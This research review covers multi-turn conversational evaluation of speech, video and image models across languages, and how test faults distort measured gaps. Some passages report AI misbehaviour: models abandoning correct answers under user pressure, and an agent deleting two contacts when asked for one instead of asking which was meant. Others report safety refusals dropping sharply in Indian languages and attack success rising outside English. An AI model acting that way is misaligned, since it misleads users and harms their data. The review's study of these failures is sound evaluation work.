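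Overlapping speech explains part of the difficulty. When Lin and colleagues gave MiniCPM-o 4.5, the best open-weight model, the same speech with one person talking at a time, its success rate rose from 19.4% to 26.8%. Labelling who was speaking, to whom and about what, and then spelling out each request, raised it only to 31.4%. Most failures therefore remained even when the model was told who wanted what.

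### Timing and answers in English and Japanese

μ-Bench doesn't compare languages, but Fukuda and colleagues compared English and Japanese in M3-DuplexBench, using about an hour of real conversation and an hour of synthetic questions and answers in each. The recorded user can't react to the model, so this is a more controlled test than a live call. It covers seven English and two Japanese open models.

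A good model replies when the user has finished and stays quiet when the user pauses. Moshi, an English model, spoke at 73% of turn ends and 26% of pauses. The Japanese model J-Moshi spoke at 32% and 23%, so it stayed silent most of the time. The other Japanese model, LLM-jp-Moshi, spoke at 84% and 69%, so it often interrupted pauses. The English model Freeze-Omni had a similar problem, at 80% and 62%, so poor timing is not specific to Japanese.

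Answers were also less accurate in Japanese. The two Japanese models scored 10.5 and 11.8 out of 100, compared with 17.0 to 26.2 for the English models. Both Japanese models are versions of Moshi with extra training on Japanese dialogue, so the gap may reflect that training as much as the language.

The most useful comparison for conversational reliability is between conversations where the history contains the model's own earlier replies and those where it contains correct ones. The English model PersonaPlex answered "Who was Lise Meitner?" with something about the Maya civilisation, and then answered that she "started out in Mexico". With the correct earlier replies in the history, it placed her early life in Austria.

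Fukuda and colleagues ran this comparison on six models. The four English models scored 3 to 8 points lower when the history contained their own replies instead of the correct ones, and the two Japanese models scored 3 and 4 points lower. These drops are 10 to 23% of the higher score in English and 19 to 27% in Japanese. This is weak evidence that the relative loss is larger in Japanese, because the scores are so low. The recorded questions may also stop making sense after a wrong reply, so part of the loss may come from the method.

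### Using tools in Indian languages

*VoiceAgentBench* has 6,134 synthetic spoken requests in English, Hindi, Bengali, Marathi, Tamil, Telugu and Malayalam. It tests a skill that agents need in calls, turning speech into the right instruction for a software tool, but it doesn't use live calls. The table shows how often systems filled in the details of a tool call correctly, in percent. The single requests cover all six Indian languages, while the dialogues are only in English and Hindi.

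| System | Single request, English | Single request, Indian languages | Dialogue, English | Dialogue, Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio 7B | 75.8 | 44.1 | 61.4 | 28.6 |
| Whisper and Qwen3 8B | 72.3 | 47.1 | 36.8 | 37.7 |
| Whisper and Gemma 3 27B | 72.7 | 47.9 | 56.8 | 35.8 |
| Whisper and Llama 3.3 70B | 72.0 | 53.7 | 61.6 | 39.3 |

Most of the language gap already appears in single requests. Kimi-Audio, the only end-to-end model in the table, scores 32 points lower in the Indian languages on single requests and 33 points lower in Hindi on dialogues. The corresponding gaps are 18 and 22 points for the Llama cascade, and 25 and 21 points for the Gemma cascade. There is no clear sign that dialogue widens the gap, but the tasks differ too much between columns to measure any extra loss.

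The Qwen cascade is the exception and did slightly better on Hindi dialogues than on English ones. It chose the right tool in 94% of Hindi dialogues but only 59% of English ones, which looks more like a fault in the English run than a strength in Hindi.

Transcription errors are a large part of the problem for cascades. Replacing Whisper's transcripts with correct ones improved the average score by at least 24% in each Indian language except Hindi. In most of these languages, a recogniser built for Indian languages achieved roughly half the improvement that correct transcripts did. Sierra also uses different recognisers for different languages because none is best in all of them, according to *μ-Bench* by Echavia, Satuluri and colleagues. This transcription benchmark is different from the test of group calls with the same name.

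Safety can also depend on language. Kimi-Audio refused 52% of harmful requests in English but only 3% in the Indian languages. This drop is not inevitable, since the Llama cascade refused more in the Indian languages (47%) than in English (39%).

Voice agents may also answer in the wrong language. AI Productivity reports that GPT-Realtime-1.5 replied in English to about 20% of prompts in other languages, including widely spoken ones. Claude did the opposite in written chat, where it usually did not switch to English when the user did.

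Live tests are spreading beyond English. *τ-Multilingual* covers customer-service calls in six languages, and *EVA-Bench Goes Multilingual* (Bogavelli, 2026) extends another voice-agent test to more languages. The τ-Voice leaderboard, cited in *Joi-Bench-Task* (2026), can also be viewed by language. But no published test appears to measure the separate effects of accents, noise and interruptions in any language except English. A company that takes calls in Korean or Hindi can't assume that the provider that copes best with accents in English will also cope best with regional accents in those languages, since even in English the effect of accents ranged from 1 to 18 points.

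## What happens when a conversation is about images, video or sound?

Models also lose accuracy in conversations about video and sound. With video, this happens even when every frame stays in the conversation, and much of the loss comes from the model's own earlier replies. A model that guesses early tends to repeat its guess instead of checking it against the video. Correct earlier replies can raise accuracy, which may be why scores rose from turn to turn in one test about images.

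### Clues about a video, one at a time

Suresh, Sonale and colleagues (2026), in *The Cost of Conversation*, applied the sharded design to 10,023 questions about 6,822 short videos. For some questions, the user asks "Which object in this video am I thinking of?" and gives clues such as "It collides with something blue." For others, the model has to say when something happens. Each question has two to seven clues that together leave only one possible answer. About two-thirds of the videos are computer-generated clips of colliding objects, and most of the rest show people doing things at home.

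The model receives 24 frames, each labelled with its time, in the first message. They stay in the conversation, so the model can check any earlier guess against them. As in the text version, FULL gives everything in one paragraph, CONCAT gives the clues as a list, and SHARDED gives one clue per turn. The clues have fixed wording and order, so the test needs no simulated user. Only the last reply is scored, whereas Laban and colleagues scored each text conversation by its best attempt.

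The 18 models averaged 51.1% accuracy in FULL, 50.0% in CONCAT and 39.3% in SHARDED. Turning the question into a list lowers accuracy by about one point, and spreading the clues over several turns lowers it by another 10.7. The paper's headline figures look larger because they express each score as a percentage of the FULL score. By that measure, models score 97.0% with the list and 75.2% in conversation, a further drop of 21.8 percentage points.

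All 18 models did worse in conversation. The table gives the average accuracy, in percent, of seven of these models over the five tasks. Some differences are off by 0.1 because of rounding.

| Model | FULL | CONCAT | SHARDED | Drop from CONCAT to SHARDED, in points | Drop as a share of FULL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 61.7 | 62.0 | 58.2 | 3.9 | 6.3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 65.1 | 64.9 | 59.7 | 5.2 | 8.0% |
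| Gemma 4 31B | 61.9 | 62.1 | 52.6 | 9.5 | 15.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 60.8 | 61.4 | 49.8 | 11.5 | 19.0% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 60.1 | 62.2 | 46.3 | 15.9 | 26.4% |
| LLaVA-Video 7B | 31.4 | 29.1 | 17.4 | 11.6 | 37.0% |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 49.0 | 49.8 | 29.3 | 20.6 | 42.0% |

GPT-5.4 and LLaVA-Video lose about the same number of points, but for LLaVA-Video that is twice as large a share of its starting score. A larger model doesn't always lose less, since Qwen3.5 397B loses more than Gemma 4 31B, both in points and as a share of its starting score.

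The two models with the smallest drops, o3 and Grok 4.3, reason before they answer, while GPT-5.4 and the Qwen3.5 models ran with reasoning turned off. This suggests that reasoning helps, although o3 did no better than other models in the original text study. A direct test would run the same model with and without reasoning. Even o3 lost 12.9 points on the task of finding when an activity starts and ends in a home video.

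Scores fall by about a quarter on average from FULL to SHARDED, compared with 39% in the original text study. These figures aren't directly comparable because the models, tasks and scoring all differ. Researchers could make a fair comparison by describing the same events in writing ("at 2.1 seconds the red cube hits the blue ball") and giving the same clues. The study didn't test this, so it shows a conversational loss on video but not whether that loss is larger or smaller than in text.

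### Early guesses, and users who object

The number of turns doesn't explain the drop in scores. In one variation, the user sends six messages saying "Let me get my thoughts in order first" and then asks the whole question. Five of the six models tested scored within three points of their FULL score.

The errors start when a model answers before it has enough clues. In the seven-clue conversations, 87% of first replies already named a specific answer, although several answers usually still fitted the clues. Models changed a wrong answer on the next turn 61.5% of the time after giving it once, but only 23.5% of the time after giving it four or more times in a row. Part of this drop must come from question difficulty, because harder questions produce longer runs of errors.

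More direct evidence comes from the turns where a new clue rules out an answer that had fitted until then. GPT-5.4 repeated the ruled-out answer 14.7% of the time, and Qwen3-VL 4B repeated it 65.0% of the time.

Users can also object to a wrong answer. On 150 questions, Suresh and colleagues told the model just before the last clue that its earlier answer was wrong. InternVL3.5 8B improved from 28.7% to 40.0%, still well below its 48.7% in FULL. Qwen3-VL 8B and GPT-4.1 each gained 2.7 points, which could be due to chance. Objecting recovered some of the loss in these models, but not all of it.

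In another trial, the user responded to each wrong guess with a clue that contradicted it, where one was available. The three models still scored 10 to 23 points below FULL.

### Removing, hiding and replacing earlier replies

To measure how much of the loss comes from the model's own replies, Suresh and colleagues edited those replies in recorded conversations on 3,218 of the questions, then had the model write only the last reply again. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

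| Model | FULL | SHARDED | Replies removed | Replies changed to "Noted." | Wrong answer planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 52.9 | 44.6 | 50.8 | 47.1 | 15.7 |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 48.1 | 35.1 | 45.1 | 42.5 | 17.6 |
| InternVL3.5 14B | 57.0 | 40.4 | 52.5 | 49.2 | 23.2 |
| LLaVA-Video 7B | 31.4 | 22.4 | 24.8 | 21.7 | 5.9 |
| Kimi-VL A3B | 31.9 | 20.8 | 27.1 | 7.9 | 8.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 56.5 | 48.2 | 53.8 | 55.1 | 46.0 |

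The SHARDED scores here are higher than in the main test because the last user message also asks for a best answer "using everything I have told you so far". Adding that sentence raised scores by about 2 to 7 points, and users can easily try it.

Removing a model's earlier replies improved the scores of all six models, by 2.4 to 12.1 points. It closed about three-quarters of the gap to FULL for Qwen3-VL and the two InternVL models, and two-thirds for GPT-4.1. For LLaVA-Video it closed only about a quarter, so most of that model's loss must have another cause. LLaVA-Video may be bad at combining clues from separate messages, even without its own replies between them.

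Removing replies also moves the user's messages closer together. This changes the position numbers that mark where each piece of text sits in the model's input, which could in principle explain the improvement. To rule that out, the researchers used reply masking, which hides the earlier replies from the model but leaves the position numbers of all other text unchanged. Masking raised scores by 2.2 to 12.6 points on the five open-weight models, about as much as removal did.

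The content of the replies also matters. Replacing each one with "Noted." helped four of the six models, even though the number of replies stayed the same. But Kimi-VL did much worse, copying "Noted." as its final answer to 2,126 of the 3,218 questions.

Planting the same wrong answer in every earlier reply lowered accuracy by 28.9 points for Qwen3-VL but only 2.2 for GPT-4.1. In a smaller experiment, the planted replies described the video wrongly but put off answering. These did not lower accuracy for Qwen3-VL or GPT-4.1, but they lowered it by 15 points for InternVL3.5 8B compared with replies of "Noted." For some models, then, the danger is in committing to an answer, and a model that waits for more information would avoid much of it.

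Masking takes no extra computing time, but if the user says "explain your second point again", the model no longer has that point. Where the user's messages make sense without the replies, a developer can also merge them into one new prompt. All four models tested both ways scored 2 to 7 points higher with the merged prompt than with masking.

### Do models stop using the video?

Earlier replies also change how much the last answer depends on the video. The annotations mark which frames contain the evidence for each question. Suresh and colleagues greyed out those frames before the last reply and compared the result with greying out the same number of other frames. If a model is using the video, losing the evidence frames should worsen its answers more than losing the others.

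When the whole question was in one message, seven models lost an average of 15.0 points more with the evidence frames greyed out than with other frames greyed out. In conversation the difference shrank to 5.7 points, and it rose back to 13.7 when the earlier replies were removed. For Qwen3-VL 8B the three differences were 22.3, 4.0 and 21.9 points. They varied much less for o3, at 19.2, 15.7 and 19.1 points.

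This result is easy to overinterpret because the frames turned grey only for the last reply. The model had written its earlier replies with the whole video available, and those replies often contain the right answer. When all 24 frames were grey, Qwen3-VL's accuracy fell from 52.5% to 5.6% in FULL, but only from 40.8% to 37.8% in conversation, where the model was using its earlier replies.

It is sensible for models to use notes that are right, but they also rely on wrong notes that the video could correct. The greying test shows where the last answer comes from, and the planted wrong answers show the errors that relying on notes can cause.

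InternVL3.5 8B still scored 20.7 points lower in conversation than with the list when it was given 48 frames instead of 24. The video can also arrive gradually, with a few new frames alongside each clue, as it might from a phone camera. Three models scored 14 to 29 points lower this way than when they waited for all the frames and clues before answering.

### Old questions about new clips, and new questions about old ones

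ReTurn, the test by Sun and colleagues, covers a different difficulty. The user shows the model several clips, and the model has to match the right question with the right clip. The test has four conditions, illustrated here with an invented example in which the correct answer is always "red".

| Condition | First clip | First question | Second clip | Last request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconfirm | A cook in a red apron | What colour is the apron? | Another cook in a red apron | Answer my first question for this clip. |
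| Reground | A cook in a blue apron | What colour is the apron? | A cook in a red apron | Answer my first question for this clip. |
| Retrieve | A cook in a red apron | How many people are there? | An empty street | What colour is the apron in the first clip? |
| Rebind | A cook in a red apron | How many people are there? | A cook in a blue apron | What colour is the apron in the first clip? |

In Reconfirm, a model can succeed by repeating its first answer. In Reground, the model has to apply the old question to the new clip, so its first answer is out of date. In both Retrieve and Rebind, the model has to go back to the old clip, but in Rebind the new clip also contains a plausible wrong answer.

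The median accuracy of 13 models on open-ended questions fell from 93.7% in a single message to 72.3% in conversation. The next table breaks this down, again using the median model.

| Condition | Single message | Two turns | Five turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconfirm | 94.9 | 92.5 | 79.5 |
| Reground | 94.9 | 80.8 | 48.5 |
| Retrieve | 92.3 | 91.7 | 78.9 |
| Rebind | 92.3 | 75.8 | 19.9 |

Models' scores fall little over two turns unless something in the conversation points to a wrong answer. Such misleading content lowers scores far more over five turns. Qwen3-Omni, for example, scored 85.9% on Rebind with two turns and 19.5% with five. Qwen3.7-Plus, which was tested only on video, fell much less, from 90.4% to 79.2%. The five-turn tasks also differ from the two-turn ones in content, so length may not explain the whole difference.

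When models fail at Rebind, they often answer from the latest clip. Sun and colleagues replaced that clip with one that suggested a different wrong answer. Qwen3-Omni's accuracy barely changed, from 52.6% to 51.7%, but its wrong answers shifted towards the one the new clip suggested. The number of answers matching that clip rose from 1 to 374 out of 1,024.

When the stronger models fail at Reground, it is rarely because they forgot the question. Qwen3-Omni correctly repeated the first question 96.8% of the time when asked, but correctly applied it to the new clip only 81.8% of the time. Accuracy rose to 95.2% when the user restated the question.

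Neutralising the earlier answer, by contrast, lowered accuracy for two of the three models and hardly changed it for the third. This is the opposite of what happened in the sharded video test, so removing earlier replies does not help in every kind of conversation. The reason may be that the earlier replies in the sharded test are guesses made while the question is still open, whereas the earlier answer in ReTurn belongs to another clip and may help the model work out what the user was asking.

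Multiple-choice versions also require the model to remember which letter stood for which option. On a sample of Reground tasks, repeating the options raised Qwen3-Omni's score from 57.8% to 99.2%, while repeating only the question raised it to 72.7%. A low multiple-choice score may therefore be mostly due to forgetting the options rather than misunderstanding the clip.

### Sound and pictures

In Rebind, all six models that accept both sound and video lost more on audio than on video. Models limited to one kind of input show a similar gap. With two turns, the four video-only models scored between 65% and 90%, and the three audio-only models scored between 19% and 55%.

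This split does not appear on Reground, where audio-only models scored between 47% and 99% and video-only models between 30% and 92%. StepAudio 3 scored 99.4% on Reground and 34.1% on Rebind, so it could apply an old question to a new sound but often failed to go back to an old sound.

Models may be worse at returning to an earlier sound than to an earlier picture, but this is uncertain because the tasks and models differed.

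The size of these losses also depends on how Sun and colleagues built the test. They looked for questions that models could answer in a single message and for conversations in which the history had a measurable effect, and they did most of this development with Qwen3-Omni. The median fall of about 20 points is therefore not an estimate of the loss in ordinary use. With a different judge that had simpler instructions, Qwen3-Omni's estimated loss fell from 17.3 points to 10.8, though all three models in that check still did worse in conversation.

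The single-message version also contains only the clip that the model needs, while the conversation contains up to four others. A model might confuse five clips just as easily if they all arrived in one message. Testing that would separate the effect of conversation from the effect of having more clips.

### False premises from the user

In *MM-Snowball*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) study conversations in which the user introduces an error, whereas everything the user says in the sharded video test is true. They built 4,992 six-turn conversations, each about a single image, and tested 11 models on 2,000 of them.

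Suppose the image shows a dog on a beach. This example is invented, but it follows their plan:

1. The user asks what animal is in the picture.
2. The user asks about a detail, such as where the animal is standing.
3. The user asks why the cat is looking at the sea.
4. The user asks what colour its collar is.
5. The user asks whether the cat's collar means that it has an owner.
6. The user asks the model to look closely at the image again.

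A good model points out at the third turn that there is no cat, and sticks to this in later turns. The table gives the percentage of correct replies at each turn for five models, as judged by GPT-5.

| Model | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 | Turn 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 1.6 | 65.6 | 37.8 | 69.3 | 64.0 | 62.6 | 78.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 65.1 | 37.5 | 61.3 | 59.5 | 65.2 | 76.4 |
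| GPT-5 | 68.0 | 39.0 | 46.7 | 51.9 | 49.4 | 77.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.3 | 35.0 | 51.0 | 24.3 | 10.6 | 74.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 61.4 | 31.6 | 1.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 33.1 |

The models start with similar accuracy but diverge in later turns. Gemini 2.5 Flash rejects the false premise about half the time when it first appears, but by the fifth turn it replies correctly only about a tenth of the time. Seed 1.6 and Kimi K2.5 lose much less accuracy, though Seed 1.6 still got all of turns 3 to 5 right in only 41.7% of conversations.

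Jiang and colleagues describe the decline as snowballing, in which the model increasingly relies on the conversation rather than the image. The recovery at the sixth turn suggests that the model could use the image all along. This is plausible and fits the results on video. But asking the model to look again also hints that something was wrong, so part of the recovery may come from the hint.

The question also changes at each turn, so a lower score at a later turn doesn't show that the conversation caused the drop. All 11 models' scores fell by 19 to 30 points at the second turn, before any false premise appeared. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to the growing conversation history, but the second question asks about finer details and may be harder. A useful control would ask the fifth question, including its false premise, in a single message. If models failed just as often, the error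 would not depend on the earlier turns.

### Questions that adapt to the replies

In *Contextualized Evaluation of Vision Language Models through Dynamic, Multi-turn Interactions*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to interview the tested model about an image. Unlike a fixed script, the interviewer can follow up on the tested model's answers. It has a list of the objects in the image and how they relate, and plays a person with a goal, such as a driver looking for a parking space. It generates ordinary questions, follow-ups, questions about plausible objects that aren't there, and questions with a false premise.

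The researchers measured hallucination as the share of the objects a model mentioned that were missing from the annotations. When the model could draw on the earlier conversation, this share began near 26%, rose to 30–32% in the first third of the conversation, and then stayed around 30%. Without it, the share was 21–25% after the opening turns.

Li and colleagues suggest that attention to the image may gradually weaken as the dialogue continues. But the rate stops rising after the first third, which doesn't fit a gradual weakening very well. Models with access to the history also tended to repeat and elaborate on their earlier claims. An imaginary bench mentioned in three replies counts three times, so some of the difference may be repetition rather than new mistakes.

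One comparison comes close to a single-turn control. The researchers turned claims from the conversations into separate yes-or-no questions and asked the same models. Qwen2.5 7B was right 66.9% of the time on the separate questions and 58.4% in conversation. InternVL3 8B fell from 61.7% to 58.5%, and GPT-4o fell only from 67.9% to 67.4%. These drops may overstate the effect of conversation, because answering yes or no is easier than describing something correctly.

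Trick questions account for only part of the errors. When the questions avoided absent objects and false premises, most measures of hallucination fell slightly but stayed higher than when the model was simply asked to describe the image. Human annotators found that wrong colours and other attributes often appeared in follow-ups, where the model gave up a correct answer under pressure from the user. Models can be at fault both for sticking to wrong replies and for dropping earlier replies too easily.

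### Why history helped in MultiVerse

MultiVerse appears to contradict much of this. Lee and colleagues tested 18 models on 647 conversations about images, usually with four turns, and many models did better as the conversation went on. LLaVA-1.5 7B scored 9.1 on the first turn and 31.8 on the fourth. The very small InternVL2.5 2B rose from 17.8 to 34.3. GPT-4o barely changed, from 48.6 to 49.1, and Qwen2.5-VL 72B fell from 52.1 to 46.2.

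The difference may arise because every model here gets the same earlier replies, which GPT-4o wrote and people checked for errors. A weak model that can't read a chart can take the figures from an earlier reply. It can also imitate GPT-4o's way of answering, which may raise its score because GPT-4o is also the judge. The questions change from turn to turn, so the rise doesn't prove that conversation makes models more accurate, but it is more striking because the later questions were meant to be harder.

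Lee and colleagues also ran the test with each model's own replies in the history. Scores were much lower overall, and Qwen2.5-VL 72B's dropped the most, by 44.64%. Fukuda and colleagues found a similar but smaller effect in spoken conversation.

The sharded video test shows both effects in a single model. Qwen3-VL 8B scored 44.6% with its own replies in the history, 15.7% with a wrong answer planted in them, and 92.7% with the right answer planted. The model relies on whatever the history contains, so its score depends on how good that history is. On this reading, the MultiVerse and video results are consistent.

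That explanation is incomplete. Qwen2.5-VL 72B had the highest first-turn score in MultiVerse, so its earlier replies should have been comparatively good, yet it lost the most. In ReTurn's Reground condition, an earlier answer can be correct for the old clip and still mislead the model about the new one. The effect of earlier replies seems to depend on whether they are right for the question the user is asking now.

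### Only in English

All five tests appear to be in English only, since their published questions are in English and none reports results in another language. It is therefore unknown whether a model that reads Thai or Swahili less well than English would rely even more on its earlier replies, or whether masking those replies would help as much.

The sharded video test would be the easiest to extend to other languages. Its clues are short sentences built from templates, and the videos need no translation. On two of the five tasks, the answer is a time or a range of times, which a program can check in any language. Translators would still have to avoid leaking information in the clues. Every question already has FULL, CONCAT and SHARDED versions, so a translated test would give the scores needed to calculate an extra loss.

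## How much of a measured gap comes from the test itself?

Faults in the test account for anywhere from about a tenth to nearly all of the measured gap, depending on the test. On a widely used mathematics test, the gap between English and other languages almost disappears for the strongest models once researchers correct the questions and the way a program reads the answers. In two studies that sorted failures by cause, the test accounted for less than half of the gap. Most of this evidence comes from single-turn tests, but the same faults can affect conversations translated from English, and most of the multilingual tests in the previous sections began as such translations.

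### Mistranslated questions and misread answers

MGSM consists of 250 school math problems in English and ten other languages. The problems come from GSM8K, which is also the source of Laban and colleagues' Math task. Peter, Vilar and colleagues ran eleven models on MGSM in *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025). GPT-5 solved 97.6% of the problems in English but only 80.0% in French, which was lower than its score in Swahili or Telugu.

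Professional translators had changed the meaning of some of the problems. A question about how many girls are not in the girl scouts lost its "not" in German, and an orange that cost "5 less" than a watermelon became one that cost "5 times less".

The program that extracted the answers was also written for English number formats. It deleted commas and treated a dot as a decimal point, so it read 2.000, two thousand in the French style, as 2. Gemma 3 27B often answered in Bengali numerals, and its Bengali score rose from 45.2% to 86.4% with a better extraction program.

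The table shows how each correction changes GPT-5's score in French, in percent.

| | Original extraction | New extraction |
|---|---|---|
| **Original questions** | 80.0 | 90.0 |
| **Corrected questions** | 88.0 | 98.4 |

With both corrections, GPT-5's English score rises to 99.6%, and the gap between English and French shrinks from 17.6 points to 1.2 points, which is three questions. French is the extreme case; averaged over all ten languages, GPT-5's gap falls from 5.4 points to 0.4.

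The extraction fix is uncontroversial, but the new questions may overstate the models' ability. Peter and colleagues looked for faults mainly in questions that most of the strong models had failed. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro translate those questions again, and repeated the process or reworded the question if models still couldn't solve it. This could replace a correct translation that models found hard, and it misses errors that models can work around. One German problem said "Thursday" instead of "Tuesday", but most models solved it anyway, and the researchers found the mistake only by reading the questions.

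A gap also remains for weaker models. Gemma 3 12B scores 6.8 points lower on average in the other languages than in English, and OpenAI's open-weight GPT OSS 20B solves 99.6% of the problems in English but 81.2% in Swahili.

Machine translation lowers scores on some tests but not others. The two models in *mmPISA-bench* (2026) did at least as well on machine-translated reading and mathematics questions as on human translations. But models in *BenchMAX* (2025) generally scored higher on carefully prepared translations than on raw machine output. In *Marco-Bench-MIF* (2025), which tests instruction following, the Spanish score was 81.4% with localised instructions and 73.7% with machine-translated ones. Translation errors probably matter most when success depends on an exact word or format.

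### What a bad translation does to the conversational loss

If translation makes a task unsolvable, a model will fail it both in a single message and over several turns. Suppose a model's true scores in both English and language X are 90 in a single message and 65 over several turns, but a tenth of the tasks in X are broken. The model then scores 81 and 58.5 in X. Its multi-turn score is 6.5 points below the English one, which looks like a language gap, but its conversational loss is 22.5 points instead of 25. Such errors create a false gap between the languages' scores and slightly hide any extra conversational loss in X.

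Translation errors in the words that connect one message to another can have the opposite effect. *The Origin of Multilingual Performance Gap* (2026), from the translation company LILT, gives a Korean example. The translation calls the first revision of a document the "modified version" and the second the "updated" one, so a user's request for "the first update" seems to refer to the second revision. A single message that described the wanted version directly would avoid the problem, so the failure would look like a conversational loss.

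Such errors may be common in translated conversations. In the study of users who switch languages, a model corrected 17.9% of the translated turns, although some of those corrections may have been unnecessary.

### Rules that become harder in another language

A correct translation can still make a task harder or easier, as with the four-word limit in the study of users who switch languages. LILT gives a similar example, a 15-word limit that is stricter in Spanish than in English. An instruction to answer only "yes" or "no" is awkward in Chinese, where people usually answer by repeating the verb.

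For *M-IFEval* (2025), Dussolle, Cardeña Díaz and colleagues wrote new instruction-following tests in French, Japanese and Spanish instead of translating the English one. They dropped rules about word counts and capital letters from the Japanese version and added rules specific to each language, such as a ban on katakana, one of the Japanese scripts.

OpenAI's o1 scored 86.7 in English and 75.7 in Japanese, a gap of 11 points. On the Japanese rules that also exist in the English test, it scored 84.8, which narrows the gap to about 2 points. Counting only those shared rules narrows Claude 3.5 Sonnet's gap from 11 points to 7. The comparison is rough because the prompts differ between languages, but it shows how much the choice of rules can change a score.

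The models followed the ban on katakana only 14.3% of the time, and they never used the Spanish letter "ñ" the required number of times. These are real weaknesses, but they don't show that models do the same task worse in another language. Dussolle and colleagues contrast the failures on "ñ" with success on an English rule to use the letter "c" at least 60 times, but a minimum is easier to meet than an exact number, and "c" is much more common than "ñ".

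### Judges that make more mistakes outside English

The reliability of LLM judges depends on the language and on what they have to decide. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) reports that Fu and Liu (2025) tested five judges in 25 languages and found an average agreement of only about 0.3 on Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect. Agreement was even lower for languages with little training data.

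*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reviews a study that compares language-model judges with people. Agreement between them, measured by average kappa, was 0.49 when they chose between two replies and 0.31 when they scored a single reply. Agreement on the choice between two replies was very low in Marathi, Bengali and Punjabi.

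Other results are more encouraging. *M-GATE* (2026) found that the average score from three judges correlated with the average from three people about equally well in languages with much, moderate and little training data (0.80, 0.77 and 0.78). In *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026), judges decided whether a model had complied with a request or refused it. They typically matched human annotators more than 85% of the time, but agreement was lower and varied more in Igbo. A narrow yes-or-no question, like a MultiChallenge rubric item, is probably easier to judge in any language than overall quality.

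A judge can also rank models well while being unreliable on individual replies. *Findings of the WMT25 Multilingual Instruction Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) compared judges with human raters on open-ended writing in ten languages. The best judges put 95% of pairs of models in the same order as the raters did. But for pairs of replies to the same prompt, even the best judges' scores matched the raters' on which reply was better, or on whether the two were equal, only 57% of the time. The published averages pool the languages, so they don't show which ones the judges did worst in.

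Random judging errors tend to make a conversational loss look smaller than it is. Suppose a judge gets 5% of verdicts wrong in English and 15% in X, whether the reply is good or bad. A true loss of 25 points in both languages then appears as 22.5 points in English and 17.5 in X, so the model seems to cope better with conversation in X. If the judge mainly rejects good replies in X, the level gap will also look too large.

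### Simulated users

Simulated users can directly distort an extra loss because they take part in the multi-turn version of a test but not the single-turn one. Suppose the simulated user ruins 2% of conversations in English and 10% in X, and the model would otherwise succeed 65% of the time in both. The multi-turn scores would then be 63.7% and 58.5%, a false extra loss of about five points.

The 2% is close to what Laban and colleagues found when they inspected English conversations. In the customer-service tests by Nguyen and colleagues, the simulated customer wrote in the wrong language in about 1.5% of its turns. That figure doesn't include other mistakes, and a simulated customer that writes fluent Thai but leaves out an order number would do more harm. Researchers can avoid the problem by setting the wording and order of the user's messages in advance, as Suresh and colleagues did in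 their video test.

### MAPS and the tasks it translated

In *MAPS*, Hofman, Brokman and colleagues (2025) translated tasks for AI agents into 11 languages. Native speakers checked a quarter of the material and judged 94.2% of it answerable, which implies an error rate of 5.8%. On GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches and other tools, an agent's accuracy averaged 47.4% in English and 35.8% in the other languages. On a security test, the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 32.7% in English to 47.3% in the other languages. They argue that a 5.8% error rate cannot explain gaps of 11.6 and 14.6 points.

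Hofman and colleagues' control experiment suggests a larger role for translation. They translated the prompts back into English before the agent saw them, which raised accuracy on GAIA to 42% and lowered the attack rate to 40.4%. Because the agent no longer needed the other language, the recovered points more plausibly reflect its weakness in that language, though Hofman and colleagues attribute them to translation. On this reading, the remaining gaps of 5.4 and 7.7 points, about half of each original gap, come mostly from information lost in translation. Translating back introduces its own errors, so this estimate is probably somewhat too high.

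*GAIA-v2-LILT* (Kim, Uhlig and Wuebker, 2026), a later audit of the GAIA tasks, found more faults. Linguists revised the tasks in five languages and changed at least 81% of them in each. After the revision, GPT-5.4's average score across the five languages rose from 38.9% to 58.3%. Its English score was 66.7%, so the gap fell from 28 points to 8. Claude Opus 4.6's gap fell from 41 points to 19.

The faults most likely to change a result were mismatches between the question and the answer key. One answer was "CUB", the three-letter code for Cuba, but the translation gave the Arabic word for a lion cub. Checking whether people can answer the question would not reveal this error.

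The linguists also replaced American references, such as roads and recycling schemes, with Korean ones. This may have made some tasks easier, so correcting errors may not account for all of the improvement. The three models still scored 19 to 30 points lower in Arabic than in English.

### How OmnilingualGAIA2 divides the gap

*OMNILINGUALGAIA2*, a Meta study by Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues (2026), gives the most detailed breakdown. Seven agents carried out tasks with simulated phone apps, such as email and a calendar, in English and ten other languages. All seven did worse outside English.

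To find out why, the researchers had a language model read the logs of failed runs by one agent, Claude Opus 4.7, and attribute each failure to the translation, the grader or the agent. Where possible, the model compared the failed run with a successful English run of the same task. Five people reviewed 140 of the model's decisions and agreed with 128.

A mistranslated task tends to fail every time, while an agent's own slips come and go. Looking only at tasks that always fail would therefore exaggerate the role of translation. The researchers sampled two groups of failures and weighted them by the number of failed runs in each:

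| Tasks in the other language | Translation | Grader | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never solved in three runs | 59% | 8% | 33% |
| Solved in some runs | 12% | 13% | 75% |
| Weighted total | 34.5% | 10.1% | 55.4% |

The weighted total describes individual runs, where Claude scores 14.0 points lower outside English. The study's main results instead count a task as solved if any of three runs succeeds, which reduces Claude's gap to 9.1 points. Translation is the most common cause of failure among tasks that fail all three runs. Caciolai and colleagues estimate that it made 6.4% of all combinations of task and language unsolvable. That share is large compared with a gap of 9.1 points, although they call it small.

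The agent's 55% may also include some grading faults. If an agent forgot to invite someone, then deleted the event and recreated it correctly, it failed for taking too many actions. The study classed this as an agent error.

Other cases are hard to classify as translation errors. One user asked the agent to "delete my contact from the US" but had two such contacts. In English, the singular shows that the user means only one, and Claude asked which one to delete. In Chinese, Japanese and Indonesian, which don't have to mark the singular, Claude usually deleted both. The study attributes this to the translation, but a real Chinese speaker might phrase the request the same way, and a careful agent would still ask.

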